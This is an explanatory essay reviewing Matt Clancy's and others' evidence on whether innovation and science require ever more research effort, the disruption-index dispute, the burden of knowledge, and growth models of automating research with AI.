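# Matt Clancy on whether ideas are getting harder to find and what it means for AI

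## What is the evidence that innovation takes more and more effort?

Matt Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, including where new technology comes from and what speeds or slows it. He taught at Iowa State University when the podcast Then Do Better interviewed him. By April 2026, when he wrote an issue of his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, he was working on the Abundance and Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. His main work is New Things Under the Sun, a website he calls a "living literature review". A typical article makes one claim about innovation and reviews the relevant academic studies. He rewrites articles when new studies come out, so the case for a claim can change years after he first made it.

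Clancy claims that innovation gets harder, meaning that a steady pace of technical progress takes more and more research. This matters for AI forecasts because, if each advance takes more research than the last, handing research to machines would speed up progress by less than one would expect from the number of machine researchers.

### How to measure the difficulty of research

The evidence starts from a piece of accounting. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy, as the product of two numbers:

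growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the yearly percentage gain divided by the research effort behind it. This equation is true by definition, so testing whether innovation takes more effort requires measuring growth and effort separately over decades and seeing how their ratio changes.

Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by dividing all spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the number of "effective researchers", the people the budget could hire if it paid for nothing else. They use spending rather than a headcount because laboratories also buy equipment and materials. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist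 earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law, which means growth of about 35% a year. In the working paper version of their article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because growth stayed at about 35% a year, research productivity must have fallen to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The size of the drop depends on whose R&D is counted. The most cautious count in the paper gives an eightfold fall, and a broad one gives a 26-fold fall.

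### Crops, medicine, machine learning and firms

Chips could be a special case. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews the other cases in the same study and adds several from elsewhere.

Crops suit this kind of measurement because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Research effort on corn and soybeans rose about sixfold on a broad measure, which includes work on pesticides and fertilisers, and more than 20-fold on a narrow measure that covers only breeding and genetic engineering. Their yields still grew no faster than before. Cotton and wheat are the first exceptions that explain the "mostly" in Clancy's title, because for long periods both research on them and the growth of their yields stayed roughly constant. Across the four crops, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell about 5% a year.

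In medicine it is hard to say which spending went to which disease, so the study counts publications and clinical trials instead, and compares them with the years of life saved by better treatment. Research productivity by these measures has also fallen over the long run. Relihan's summary for MIT Sloan, *New ideas are getting harder to find*, reports that since the 1970s the years of life saved per cancer publication fell by a factor of 1.2, and the years saved per clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8. The size of the decline can therefore depend heavily on which input is counted. Cancer research did become more productive for about a decade after 1975, but Clancy notes that most such periods of improvement came before 1990.

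For machine learning, Clancy cites a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who measured effort by the number of different people publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 such measures for computer vision. The number of researchers in computer vision grew about tenfold or more, but progress did not visibly speed up. Besiroglu found the same in language processing and in machine learning on graphs. The thesis leaves out the computing power researchers used and any progress since 2020.

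These case studies were all hand-picked, so as a check Bloom and his co-authors also looked at publicly traded US firms, using growth in sales, staff, market value and revenue per worker as rough measures of innovation. They found research productivity falling in more than 85% of the firms, by an average of about 10% a year. Sales can grow for many reasons other than invention, such as entering a new market, and Clancy says this evidence would not be very convincing on its own. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the exercise for Germany and China in 2020, and found a decline in Germany similar to the American one and a much steeper decline in China.

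### Whole industries and economies

In 2021, Guzey and Rischel raised a more basic objection to case studies. Perhaps every technology runs into diminishing returns, but progress as a whole does not, because inventors keep moving on to new technologies. Cars, for example, made faster horses unnecessary. Answering this objection requires a measure that captures both new technologies and improvements to old ones.

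The usual measure of innovation across a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much output the economy gets from a given mix of labour, capital and other inputs. A cheaper process raises TFP, and a new, more valuable product can too. For the United States, Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with research effort by decade since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of effort, fell by a factor of 41, a little over 5% a year. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth increased by more than research effort did.

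The results for other countries are less consistent. Clancy reports a working paper by Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) that covers 1996 to 2015. TFP growth per effective researcher rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was too small to distinguish from chance. In manufacturing as a whole, research productivity fell in all five countries studied (Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States). The results for information services were mixed, and in Germany research productivity in that sector was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

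Using TFP, the broadest measure, addresses the objection about new technologies, but TFP also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with research, such as when people spend more of their income on services or workers stop moving to where the jobs are. In his OECD essay, Clancy cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to changes of this kind.

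### What patents add

Patents seem like a good measure of innovation, since each one is supposed to describe something new and useful. Clancy added them to his review in December 2022. At first sight, they contradicted his view that innovation takes more and more effort, because the number of US patents per effective researcher had held roughly steady over the long run and had recently risen.

He gives two reasons for distrusting that count. Inventors have become more inclined to patent their inventions, partly because they can now legally patent more kinds of things. And a small share of patents holds most of the value, so the total is a poor measure of how many valuable inventions there are.

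To identify the valuable patents, Clancy relies on Kalyani's *The Creativity Decline* (2022). Kalyani searched patents for technical phrases that no patent had used in the previous five years, and called a patent "creative" if its share of new phrases was at least twice the average for its type of technology. About 15% qualify. Creative patents tend to accompany new products, higher share prices and faster productivity growth at the firm, while other patents generally do not. The number of creative patents per person has fallen since at least 1990. Clancy thinks the true decline is steeper, because the number of effective researchers has grown faster than the population. Computing patents are an exception, as they multiplied between 1980 and 1995 before they also declined.

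### Two objections and Clancy's replies

Clancy accepts that the case studies miss some of what research produces. Crop scientists also work on resistance to drought and pests, and chip designers work on energy use, but bushels per acre and transistors per chip don't measure that work. Still, he finds it hard to believe that research has shifted toward these other goals enough to explain the apparent fall in research productivity. If research is as productive as ever, and corn research grew sixfold while yields kept growing at the same rate, then the amount of research aimed at yields cannot have grown, and its share of the total must have fallen by 83%. If corn research grew 20-fold, that share must have fallen by 95%. For chips, the share of research aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

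The arithmetic is right, but shifts that large do happen in single firms. According to Bloom and colleagues, semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010. The better answer to the critic is that their most cautious count, which includes only the part of each firm's R&D that matches its share of semiconductor patents, still shows the eightfold fall. This correction accounts for firms branching out into other products, but it accounts less well for chip research that went into saving energy.

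The other objection is that progress is linear, and economists have created the problem by expecting it to be exponential. If a cook invents one recipe a year, their recipe book grows by 10% when it has ten recipes and by 1% when it has a hundred, even though the cook has not got any worse.

Whether research productivity appears to be falling can depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In the OECD essay, Clancy points out that US agricultural research was roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the same yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and his co-authors would call that falling research productivity, while a critic would say that nothing had changed.

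Clancy replies that growth models already allow for the cook. They assume that a fixed amount of research *resources* produces a fixed number of new ideas, which is the linear view. But a fixed number of effective researchers does not mean fixed resources. Write A for the level of technology, S for the number of effective researchers and w for the wage. The research budget is then w × S, and if each unit of resources always yields the same gain α, the yearly gain in technology is

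gain in A = α × w × S

In these models, wages rise in proportion to technology (A) because better technology makes workers more productive. If the number of effective researchers (S) stays fixed, the research budget therefore grows in proportion to A. The yearly gain in A does too, so the percentage growth rate, which is that gain divided by A, stays constant. A thousand effective researchers in 2000 had better computers and more knowledge to draw on than a thousand in 1950, which should have been enough to keep growth exponential, but the data show that it was not.

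This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Bloom and his co-authors overlooked the difference between linear and exponential growth, but it depends on what Clancy calls "seemingly reasonable assumptions", above all that wages keep pace with technology. A critic could also still look at the corn figures and see no reason to call a steady gain of 1.5 bushels a decline. Clancy's simpler answer is that people are used to progress in percentages, such as computers that double in speed and incomes that rise a few percent a year, and keeping that up takes more and more work. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "harder". Bloom and his co-authors themselves say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

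### Are ideas scarce, or is growth?

The most serious recent challenge accepts the figures on growth and effort but disputes that they show ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) object that Bloom and his co-authors never observe ideas. Bloom and his co-authors observe growth, assume that ideas produced it, and conclude from disappointing growth that ideas must be scarce. Fort and her co-authors test the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth, by matching patents to Census Bureau records of all US nonfarm firms with employees from 1977 onwards.

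To measure the link from research to ideas, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) estimated how many more patents a firm gets when it spends more on R&D. A 10% increase in R&D was associated with about 2.6% more patents in 1977–1981 and about 4.8% more in 2012–2016. The response was also flat or rising for patents weighted by citations and for "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In a May 2026 revision, they add that firms now get about one and a half times as many patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar as in the late 1970s.

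Fort and colleagues measured the link from ideas to growth by comparing the growth of a firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker. The link got stronger over the four decades, but the growth that a firm's own patents didn't explain fell from the 1990s on. They suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs.

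A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk presents these results to general readers and blames markets. It relies on a finding from the first version of the paper that R&D now yields less patent value, as measured by the stock market, even though breakthroughs per dollar have risen. It also cites research by Ryan Decker and others, who found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. On this reading, firms still produce inventions but have trouble selling them.

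The rise in plain patent numbers counts little, if at all, against Clancy, since he had found the same in 2022 and explained why he discounts it. The results on quality count more against him, because Kalyani's creative patents decline and the breakthrough patents do not. But the two measures are more alike than this suggests. Asterisk reports three times as many breakthroughs per R&D dollar as in 1977, but in the 2026 version breakthroughs per dollar surge with the computing and internet boom, then fall sharply, though they end above where they began. Kalyani's computing patents also boomed and then fell. Both series are consistent with inventors having partly used up the opportunities in a rich new field. They differ on whether today's level is above or below that of the 1970s, and Kalyani divides by population while Fort and her co-authors divide by research spending.

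Patent counts, however they are weighted, miss the many inventions that firms keep secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be the more important source of growth and could be getting scarcer. If patents had become trivial, they should now predict a firm's growth less well, but Fort and colleagues find that patents predict it at least as well as before. Their estimates concern the number of new patents a year, though, and they note that a larger number each year need not mean faster percentage growth in the stock of ideas, which is what Bloom and his co-authors are discussing. Both sides could be right if researchers produce patents as readily as ever but each new patent adds a smaller fraction to what people already know.

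The market explanation could hold for crops, if breeders produce better seeds that farmers are slow to buy, but it fits chips badly. Progress in chips is measured by the number of transistors on chips that companies had already put on sale, and that number kept doubling on schedule. A failure to bring inventions to market therefore cannot explain why each doubling took so many more researchers than the last.

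Another challenge does not rely on patents. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that a given increase in R&D now raises a firm's TFP by much more than it used to. They conclude that the results of R&D must also go out of date faster, as rivals overtake them. If they are right, a firm has to keep increasing its R&D to hold its position, and research effort across the economy could rise even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

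Clancy does not appear to have published a reply to Fort and her co-authors. In his OECD essay, which came out before their paper, he concedes part of their case. He writes that none of the studies he reviews measures ideas directly, and that it is unclear how anyone would count them. He does maintain that constant percentage progress in technology has, with few exceptions, taken more and more research, but he leaves the cause open. Discoveries may get harder to make once the easy ones are gone, or the institutions that support research may have got worse.

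## Is science getting harder too, and does the burden of knowledge explain it?

In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy extends his argument from technology to science. He claims that a discovery of a given "size" now takes more effort than it used to, though he doesn't claim that science is ending or that scientists are about to run out of ideas. This is harder to test than his claim about technology, because discoveries have no standard measure like bushels per acre for crops. Clancy therefore compares several rough measures of new discoveries' importance with the growing number of scientists.

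### Papers, prizes and citations

The number of papers, the simplest measure of scientific output, shows no sign of a slowdown. Over the last century it grew in step with the number of authors, at about two papers per author, and that ratio has risen in recent decades. Clancy gives this little weight, for much the same reason he discounts raw patent counts. Scientists need to publish, and editors and reviewers decide what is publishable, so scientists who make fewer big discoveries can write more papers about small ones.

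Nobel prizes go to discoveries that almost everyone considers important. Using a database of prize-winning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine, Clancy calculated what share of them were less than 20 years old at the time of the award. The share averaged about 90% before the 1970s and was close to 50% by 2015. Clancy doubts that this is because the committees have a backlog and want to honour older scientists before they die, since they still reward recent work when they think it important enough. For example, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less than a decade after their main discoveries. But a committee with a long backlog could still honour an exceptional discovery ahead of older ones.

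In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen got around the timing of awards by asking scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and pick the more important one. Physicists favoured the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and rated later work lower. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated above those from the first half, with no clear trend after 1950. Clancy thinks even a flat trend is evidence that science is getting harder, because there were far more scientists and papers in 1980 than in 1950, and the best discovery from a large pool should normally beat the best from a small one. The comparison assumes that scientists can judge recent work as well as work that has been in textbooks for decades. The prizes also have no category for computer science, where some of the extra researchers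 went.

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) used citations instead, calculating a new paper's chance of ever joining the 0.1% most-cited papers in its field, even for one year. In small fields, more than one paper in a thousand reached that group at some point, but in the largest fields a smaller share did. The 50 most-cited papers also kept their places from year to year more often in large fields. Since fields tend to grow, Clancy reads this as a trend over time. A concern is that older papers have had longer to collect citations. Authors in a crowded field may also cite the same few classics to show where their work belongs, however good the newer papers are.

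Staša Milojević extracted phrases from the titles of papers and counted how many different ones appeared in a random set of 10,000, a measure that doesn't depend on what scientists think of each other's work. The number rose for most of the twentieth century, slowed from the 1970s and eventually dipped. Similarly, the number of distinct keywords that authors chose for their own papers grew more slowly than the number of papers between 1999 and 2013. Clancy takes this to mean that fields are expanding more slowly. But scientists can also make a large discovery about a topic they already study, and counting phrases would miss it.

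Scientists also give a smaller share of their citations to recent papers than they did in the 1950s, mostly because reference lists have grown longer. The number of citations to recent work has barely fallen, while citations to older work have multiplied. The older discoveries may have been bigger. Cui, Wu and Evans suggested in 2022 that scientists are older on average, so they cite papers from early in their careers and, as reviewers, ask others to do the same.

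Clancy also looked at which papers US patents cite, because inventors have less reason than academics to please senior scientists. The share of these citations going to papers from the previous five years fell too. Among patents that cite any research, the average number of citations to such recent papers fell from about 4 per patent around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015. However, Clancy pooled all technologies, so a shift towards inventions that use older science could explain part of the fall.

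### Do the measures share the same weaknesses?

Clancy accepts that each of these measures has holes, but adds that "they are not the same holes". If he is right, the measures together are stronger evidence than any one alone, because a skeptic would have to explain each one away separately.

Several of the alternative explanations overlap, though. Older scientists who prefer older work could influence Nobel nominations, survey answers, the list of top-cited papers and the references in new papers. Only the topic counts and the patent citations are fairly safe from this problem. That leaves Clancy with perhaps three independent pieces of evidence instead of six. Their agreement is still some evidence that science is getting harder.

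The average paper could also contain less because scientists are splitting findings across more papers, even if each finding takes no more work. To show that discoveries take more effort, Clancy needs evidence that major discoveries have not kept up with the number of scientists. The Nobel survey is evidence of that kind, and he added another example in December 2022.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

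The new evidence used the consolidation–disruption index, or CD index, which scores a paper by how later authors cite it. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If a discovery makes older work obsolete, people should cite the discovery and stop citing what came before, which gives a high score. If it is a small improvement, they will keep citing the older work alongside it, which gives a lower score. Clancy notes that the index passed some early checks. Nobel-winning papers tend to score high, and review articles score lower than the papers they review.

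Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. Average scores fell substantially in every major field. Clancy noticed that the fall came mainly from an increase in incremental papers, from a few thousand a year in 1945 to nearly 200,000 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers rose until about 1995, then fell back to near its 1945 level. On his reading, science produces about as many breakthroughs as it used to, despite having more researchers.

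Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to papers with no recorded references. For these papers, B and R are both zero, so they score 1 once anyone cites them. They became less common over time. Park and his co-authors had included them in their averages, but a bug in plotting software hid them in the charts of the scores. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline in science almost vanished, and the decline in patents shrank substantially. They also checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them. They think the falling average mostly reflects better record-keeping.

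Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that their critics relied on a poor database. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, none of which would normally have references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers. The original study's database contained 48 of them and had recorded the references correctly for 45. When Park and his co-authors left out all papers without references, disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In a regression that controls for missing references, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, which is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

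The reply shows that missing references don't explain the whole decline, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline remains without them. Holst and colleagues also found that the decline in the original study's data nearly disappeared when they dropped the top scores, though this removes genuinely disruptive papers as well as faulty records. Scores are so tightly bunched that a gain of 0.082 would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. A fall of 15 percentile points can therefore correspond to a very small change in score.

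Clancy had been somewhat reassured by a test in which Park and colleagues shuffled citations while keeping the length of each reference list. The scores declined less in the shuffled data than in the real data, which suggested that longer reference lists did not fully explain the decline. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the real and shuffled data. Park and colleagues reply that the shuffling preserves R, and that when they recalculated the scores without it, only the scores for the real data declined. This reply is less convincing than it seems, because hardly any papers in the shuffled data cite both a given paper and its references, so the recalculated score stays close to 1 almost regardless of how citation habits change.

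Another objection is that every paper's score should fall as the literature grows and there is more to cite. The Economist's article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a reanalysis along these lines, which found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the index in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most-Cited Reference*, where they found that the length of a paper's reference list makes no difference to its score after they account for how far the paper displaces its most-cited reference and what they call a burden factor.

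Park and his co-authors can also point to nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some based on text or product data instead of citations. They helped compile the list themselves, in Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). One of the studies covers 463,000 physics papers and finds a decline from about the 1960s onwards, using a measure that isn't easily affected by changes in the number of references.

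Even so, a real decline in the index may not mean that discovery has declined. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant later papers can score 0.33, if two cite it alone and one cites it with its references. They also looked at a 2026 study of ageing scientists and found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they give is that researchers in some countries replace internationally known references with local ones, which has little to do with breakthroughs. The choice of measure can even reverse the trend. Brainard (2025), in *Studies making lasting paradigm shifts are on the rise*, reports on a new metric by which "persistently disruptive" papers are increasing.

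The CD index therefore supports Clancy's case less than it seemed to in 2022. His finding that the number of breakthroughs has stayed flat is especially vulnerable to missing references. If faulty records inflated the number of highly disruptive papers in 1945, the true number has grown since then, and science has gained more from its extra researchers than he thought.

### How the burden of knowledge works

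Clancy also has a theoretical reason to expect science to get harder, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones 2005) starts from the fact that people can inherit machines and buildings but not expertise. Everyone has to learn what earlier generations discovered in a limited time.

As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing. They can also learn a narrower field, but then they will more often have ideas they can't carry out alone. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so the project began to lag until Federico Faggin took over that work. If each invention needs more people, and each of them has spent longer in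 training, the same number of researchers will produce fewer inventions.

Jones's model makes this precise. Let D be the depth of knowledge in a field and b the breadth that an inventor chooses to learn. The cost of education is

E = (b × D)^ε

where ε is any positive number. If D doubles and inventors spend no more on education, they can cover only half the breadth. Each new idea requires a random breadth of expertise, so a narrower inventor is more likely to need a partner. The depth of knowledge in turn depends on the economy's productivity, X:

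D = X^δ

Progress makes the burden heavier if δ is positive and lighter if δ is negative, because in the negative case new ideas replace or simplify old ones. Jones does not assume either case, and looks in the data for evidence of which has happened.

Jones collected the ages of 55,000 inventors and matched them to their patents. The age at first innovation rose by 0.6 years per decade, US team size grew by 17% per decade, and his measure of specialisation increased by 6% per decade. The model also predicts that training should take about equally long in every field, because people choose careers partly by what they pay, but that fields with more to learn should have narrower specialists and larger teams. Jones found this pattern too, and it is some of his best evidence because a general fashion for teamwork would not explain why teams are larger where there is more to know.

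Clancy reviewed this literature in "Are ideas getting harder to find because of the burden of knowledge?" According to Buteau's summary in *Lessons from Matt Clancy / Matthew Clancy*, he reports that mathematicians and economists are older than they used to be when they publish their first solo paper in a top journal. The results on age at first patent are more mixed, which weakens the evidence for one of the trends Jones found. Clancy also notes that larger teams' papers and patents tend to get more citations, as one would expect if teams combine knowledge that no single member has.

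The average age of scientists is a poor measure of the burden of knowledge, because it can rise for other reasons. Nintil's *Age and science* quotes a study which found that in 1993 the scientific workforce was 4.9 years younger on average than its rates of entry and exit implied, so its average age was going to rise even if scientists had nothing more to learn. This problem applies less to the age at which people make their first contribution.

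### The critics

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that knowledge often doesn't accumulate. Astronomers once spent their lives mastering Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circled the Earth on loops within loops. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and later astronomers could improve on his model without learning most of the old one. Tabarrok adds that researchers can buy tools built with other people's knowledge. For example, a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one.

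These examples show that the burden can get lighter, which Jones's model allows for when δ is negative. This may have happened in physics. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work followed changes in training and in the importance of theory, most strikingly in physics around the emergence of quantum mechanics. But the examples don't show that the burden usually gets lighter. Students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and Jones's inventors became more specialised over the decades he studied, even though their tools kept improving.

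Tabarrok's other explanation is that academic institutions have decayed, with cautious funders and reviewers rewarding incremental work by established researchers. That could make scientists older and teams larger even without a burden of knowledge. It explains Jones's data less well, because they come from patents and show the same trends across many technologies and research environments.

Gilliam, who writes about the history of research on his blog FreakTakes, used to believe the burden of knowledge hypothesis but now calls it "flimsy". In *When do ideas get easier to find*, he draws on a model that the historian of science Gerald Holton published in 1962. Holton compared researchers to explorers looking for islands. In a closed sea, each discovery leaves fewer islands to find, and eventually the explorers lose interest. But some islands turn out to be the edge of a continent, with much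 more to explore. Röntgen seemed to have found everything important about X-rays by 1895, but the discovery in 1912 that crystals diffract them transformed two fields. Particle accelerators improved exponentially for decades because physicists kept inventing new designs, though each soon reached its limits.

Gilliam thinks science now opens too few of these new branches because universities discourage it. He cites research showing that a scientist who makes a major change of subject is now less than half as likely to write a highly cited paper as one who did so in the 1970s. Very original papers often become highly cited eventually, but sometimes only after the author's tenure decision.

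Holton's model shows that diminishing returns within each field need not slow science as a whole if new fields appear fast enough. It doesn't show that they still do, and Gilliam himself thinks they don't. He disagrees with Clancy mainly about the cause. Scientists who change subject have become less successful, which could be because universities punish people for moving or because a new field takes longer to learn than it did fifty years ago, so it fits both accounts. Gilliam admits he can't rule out the burden of knowledge. Jones's comparison between fields is a good reason to think the burden is real, but neither side has shown how much of the fall in research productivity it explains.

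### What it would mean for AI

The burden of knowledge comes from a human limitation: people spend decades learning, and their expertise dies with them. Developers can train an AI system once and copy it, so every copy starts with everything the first one learned. One system could also cover several specialties and do work that now needs a team. If Jones is right, AI could remove this source of difficulty, even if science remains hard for other reasons.

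Clancy does not appear to have drawn this inference. *Science is getting harder* appeals to the burden of knowledge but doesn't discuss AI, and in Buteau's summary his argument about AI concerns which research tasks machines can do, not how long researchers take to train. In February 2025, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times interviewed him about why progress has slowed. The introduction quoted in ArnoldIT's *Innovation* (2025) offers two explanations: Western culture has become too averse to risk, or scientists have already made the easiest discoveries. Copying a trained system would not remove either problem. Cautious funders could still turn down its best proposals, and the remaining discoveries would still be the harder ones.

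## What happens to economic growth if machines take over research?

Economists usually approach this question with the semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas drive growth but get harder to find. If A is the stock of ideas, or roughly the level of technology, then

growth rate of A = research effort × A^(−β)

where β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth that a given amount of research produces. (The full equation also has a constant, which makes no difference here.)

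For growth to stay steady, research effort has to rise fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. When A grows at a rate g, the term A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of β × g, so effort must grow at β × g too. Rearranging gives

steady growth rate = growth rate of researchers ÷ β

The model is only "semi" endogenous because, although people inside it produce the ideas, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given. If that number stops rising, growth fades towards zero. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) uses a β of 3, which comes from Jones's study of research productivity with Bloom. At that value, ideas can grow by 1% a year only if research effort grows by 3% a year. If effort stayed flat, that 1% growth rate would halve in about 33 years.

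### Human inventors and robot inventors

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains without equations what such models predict. He measures technology on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness. A Type 1 civilisation uses all the sunlight that reaches its planet, and each step of 0.1 on the scale means ten times as much energy. Humanity is at about 0.7. Clancy assumes everyone works as an inventor and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last.

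With human inventors, he assumes the population grows by 0.7% a year and so doubles every century. The number of inventors rises as fast as the difficulty, so each step takes a century. If the population grew twice as fast, each step would take 50 years. If it stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before.

Robots change this because a richer economy can build more of them, whereas people don't have more children because the economy has grown. Clancy assumes the number of robots rises tenfold with each step. Each step is twice as hard as the last but has ten times as many inventors, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes 100 years, the following ones take 20 years, 4 years and 0.8 years. After reaching Type 1, this civilisation would need less than three months to harness the energy of its whole galaxy. Clancy points out that the speed of light would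 prevent this.

Ideas get harder to find just as quickly in the robot case as in the human one. Research productivity, measured the way Bloom and his co-authors do, would halve with each step even as growth became five times faster. Falling research productivity therefore can't by itself rule out an acceleration driven by AI. Growth speeds up when the number of researchers, human or robot, grows faster than the difficulty of research. If robots only quadrupled with each step, growth would still accelerate, but if they less than doubled, it would slow down.

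### When machines do only part of the work

In the cases so far, either people or robots do all the research. Clancy takes a more realistic case from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who proposed the burden of knowledge) and Charles Jones. They divide innovation into a very large number of tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and bringing a product to market. Every task is essential, so nobody can skip one or make up for it by doing more of another.

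If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, people will do only 10% of the original tasks after a century. Even then, growth doesn't look much like the robot case, because however fast the robots work, the next step has to wait for the people. Clancy compares the process to a class project in which nobody can leave until every student has finished.

The number of people available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year, 0.7% from population growth and 2.3% from workers whose old tasks machines have taken over, so it doubles about every 23 years. Since each step takes twice as much work as the last, every step takes about 23 years. Steps come more than four times as fast as with human inventors alone, but growth never accelerates.

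This result depends on the rate of automation, not on the share of tasks that machines already do. Whether people start the year with 99% of the tasks or 1%, losing 2.3% of them frees the same proportion of workers for the rest. This holds until machines do everything, when the robot case applies. Automation can also keep growth going when the population is constant. Labour per remaining task would still rise by 2.3% a year, and a step would take about 30 years.

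Growth that is faster but doesn't accelerate could still be worth a lot. In April 2026, Clancy estimated that a single year of 2.1% growth in US income per person, instead of the usual 2%, would be worth about $1.2 trillion in extra income and longer lives.

Clancy thinks this case matches what has happened since computers arrived. Word processors, statistical software and search engines took over one research task after another, while overall growth stayed steady or slowed. Charles Jones makes a similar point about the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows by about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. This history is only weak evidence against a later growth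 explosion, because the theory predicts steady growth as long as people still have essential tasks to do.

### Can machines make up for the tasks they can't do?

Clancy thinks the most critical assumption is that every task is essential. Suppose machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If scientists could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis, automating analysis would be almost as good as automating everything, and growth could accelerate.

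Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when one task is a poor replacement for another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. For two equally important tasks and a σ of one half,

output = 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task. If both are 10, output is 5. If machines make a infinite, output rises only to 10, and to get any further someone has to do more of b.

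Clancy thinks human work is a bottleneck for a large share of research tasks, but he presents this as his own view and gives no estimate of σ. His January 2025 review, *Prediction technologies and innovation*, has some relevant evidence on tools that help researchers choose what to try, which is one part of research that AI can take over.

Kim studied Phaser, a program released in 2003 that helps biologists work out the shapes of proteins, but only those similar to proteins with known shapes. In protein families with a known shape, the number of solved structures rose by 7% relative to other families. Many of the extra structures seemed unimportant, as they were less likely to appear in journals or be cited in patents. Tranchero studied 1,259 searches for links between genes and diseases. Drug companies filed more patents after a link was reported, even though about 85% of the links did not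 hold up in later studies. True links led to several times as many extra patent applications as false ones, which suggests that companies can partly tell them apart. But companies still have to test the predictions, so these tools are a poor substitute for experiments.

Prediction tools can also slow research by leading everyone to explore the same options. Hoelzemann and co-authors had people choose among five options with unknown payouts over two rounds. When they told participants which option had a middling payout, many took it, and the group was less likely to find the best one. Clancy compares such tools to a streetlight because people are tempted to search where they can see.

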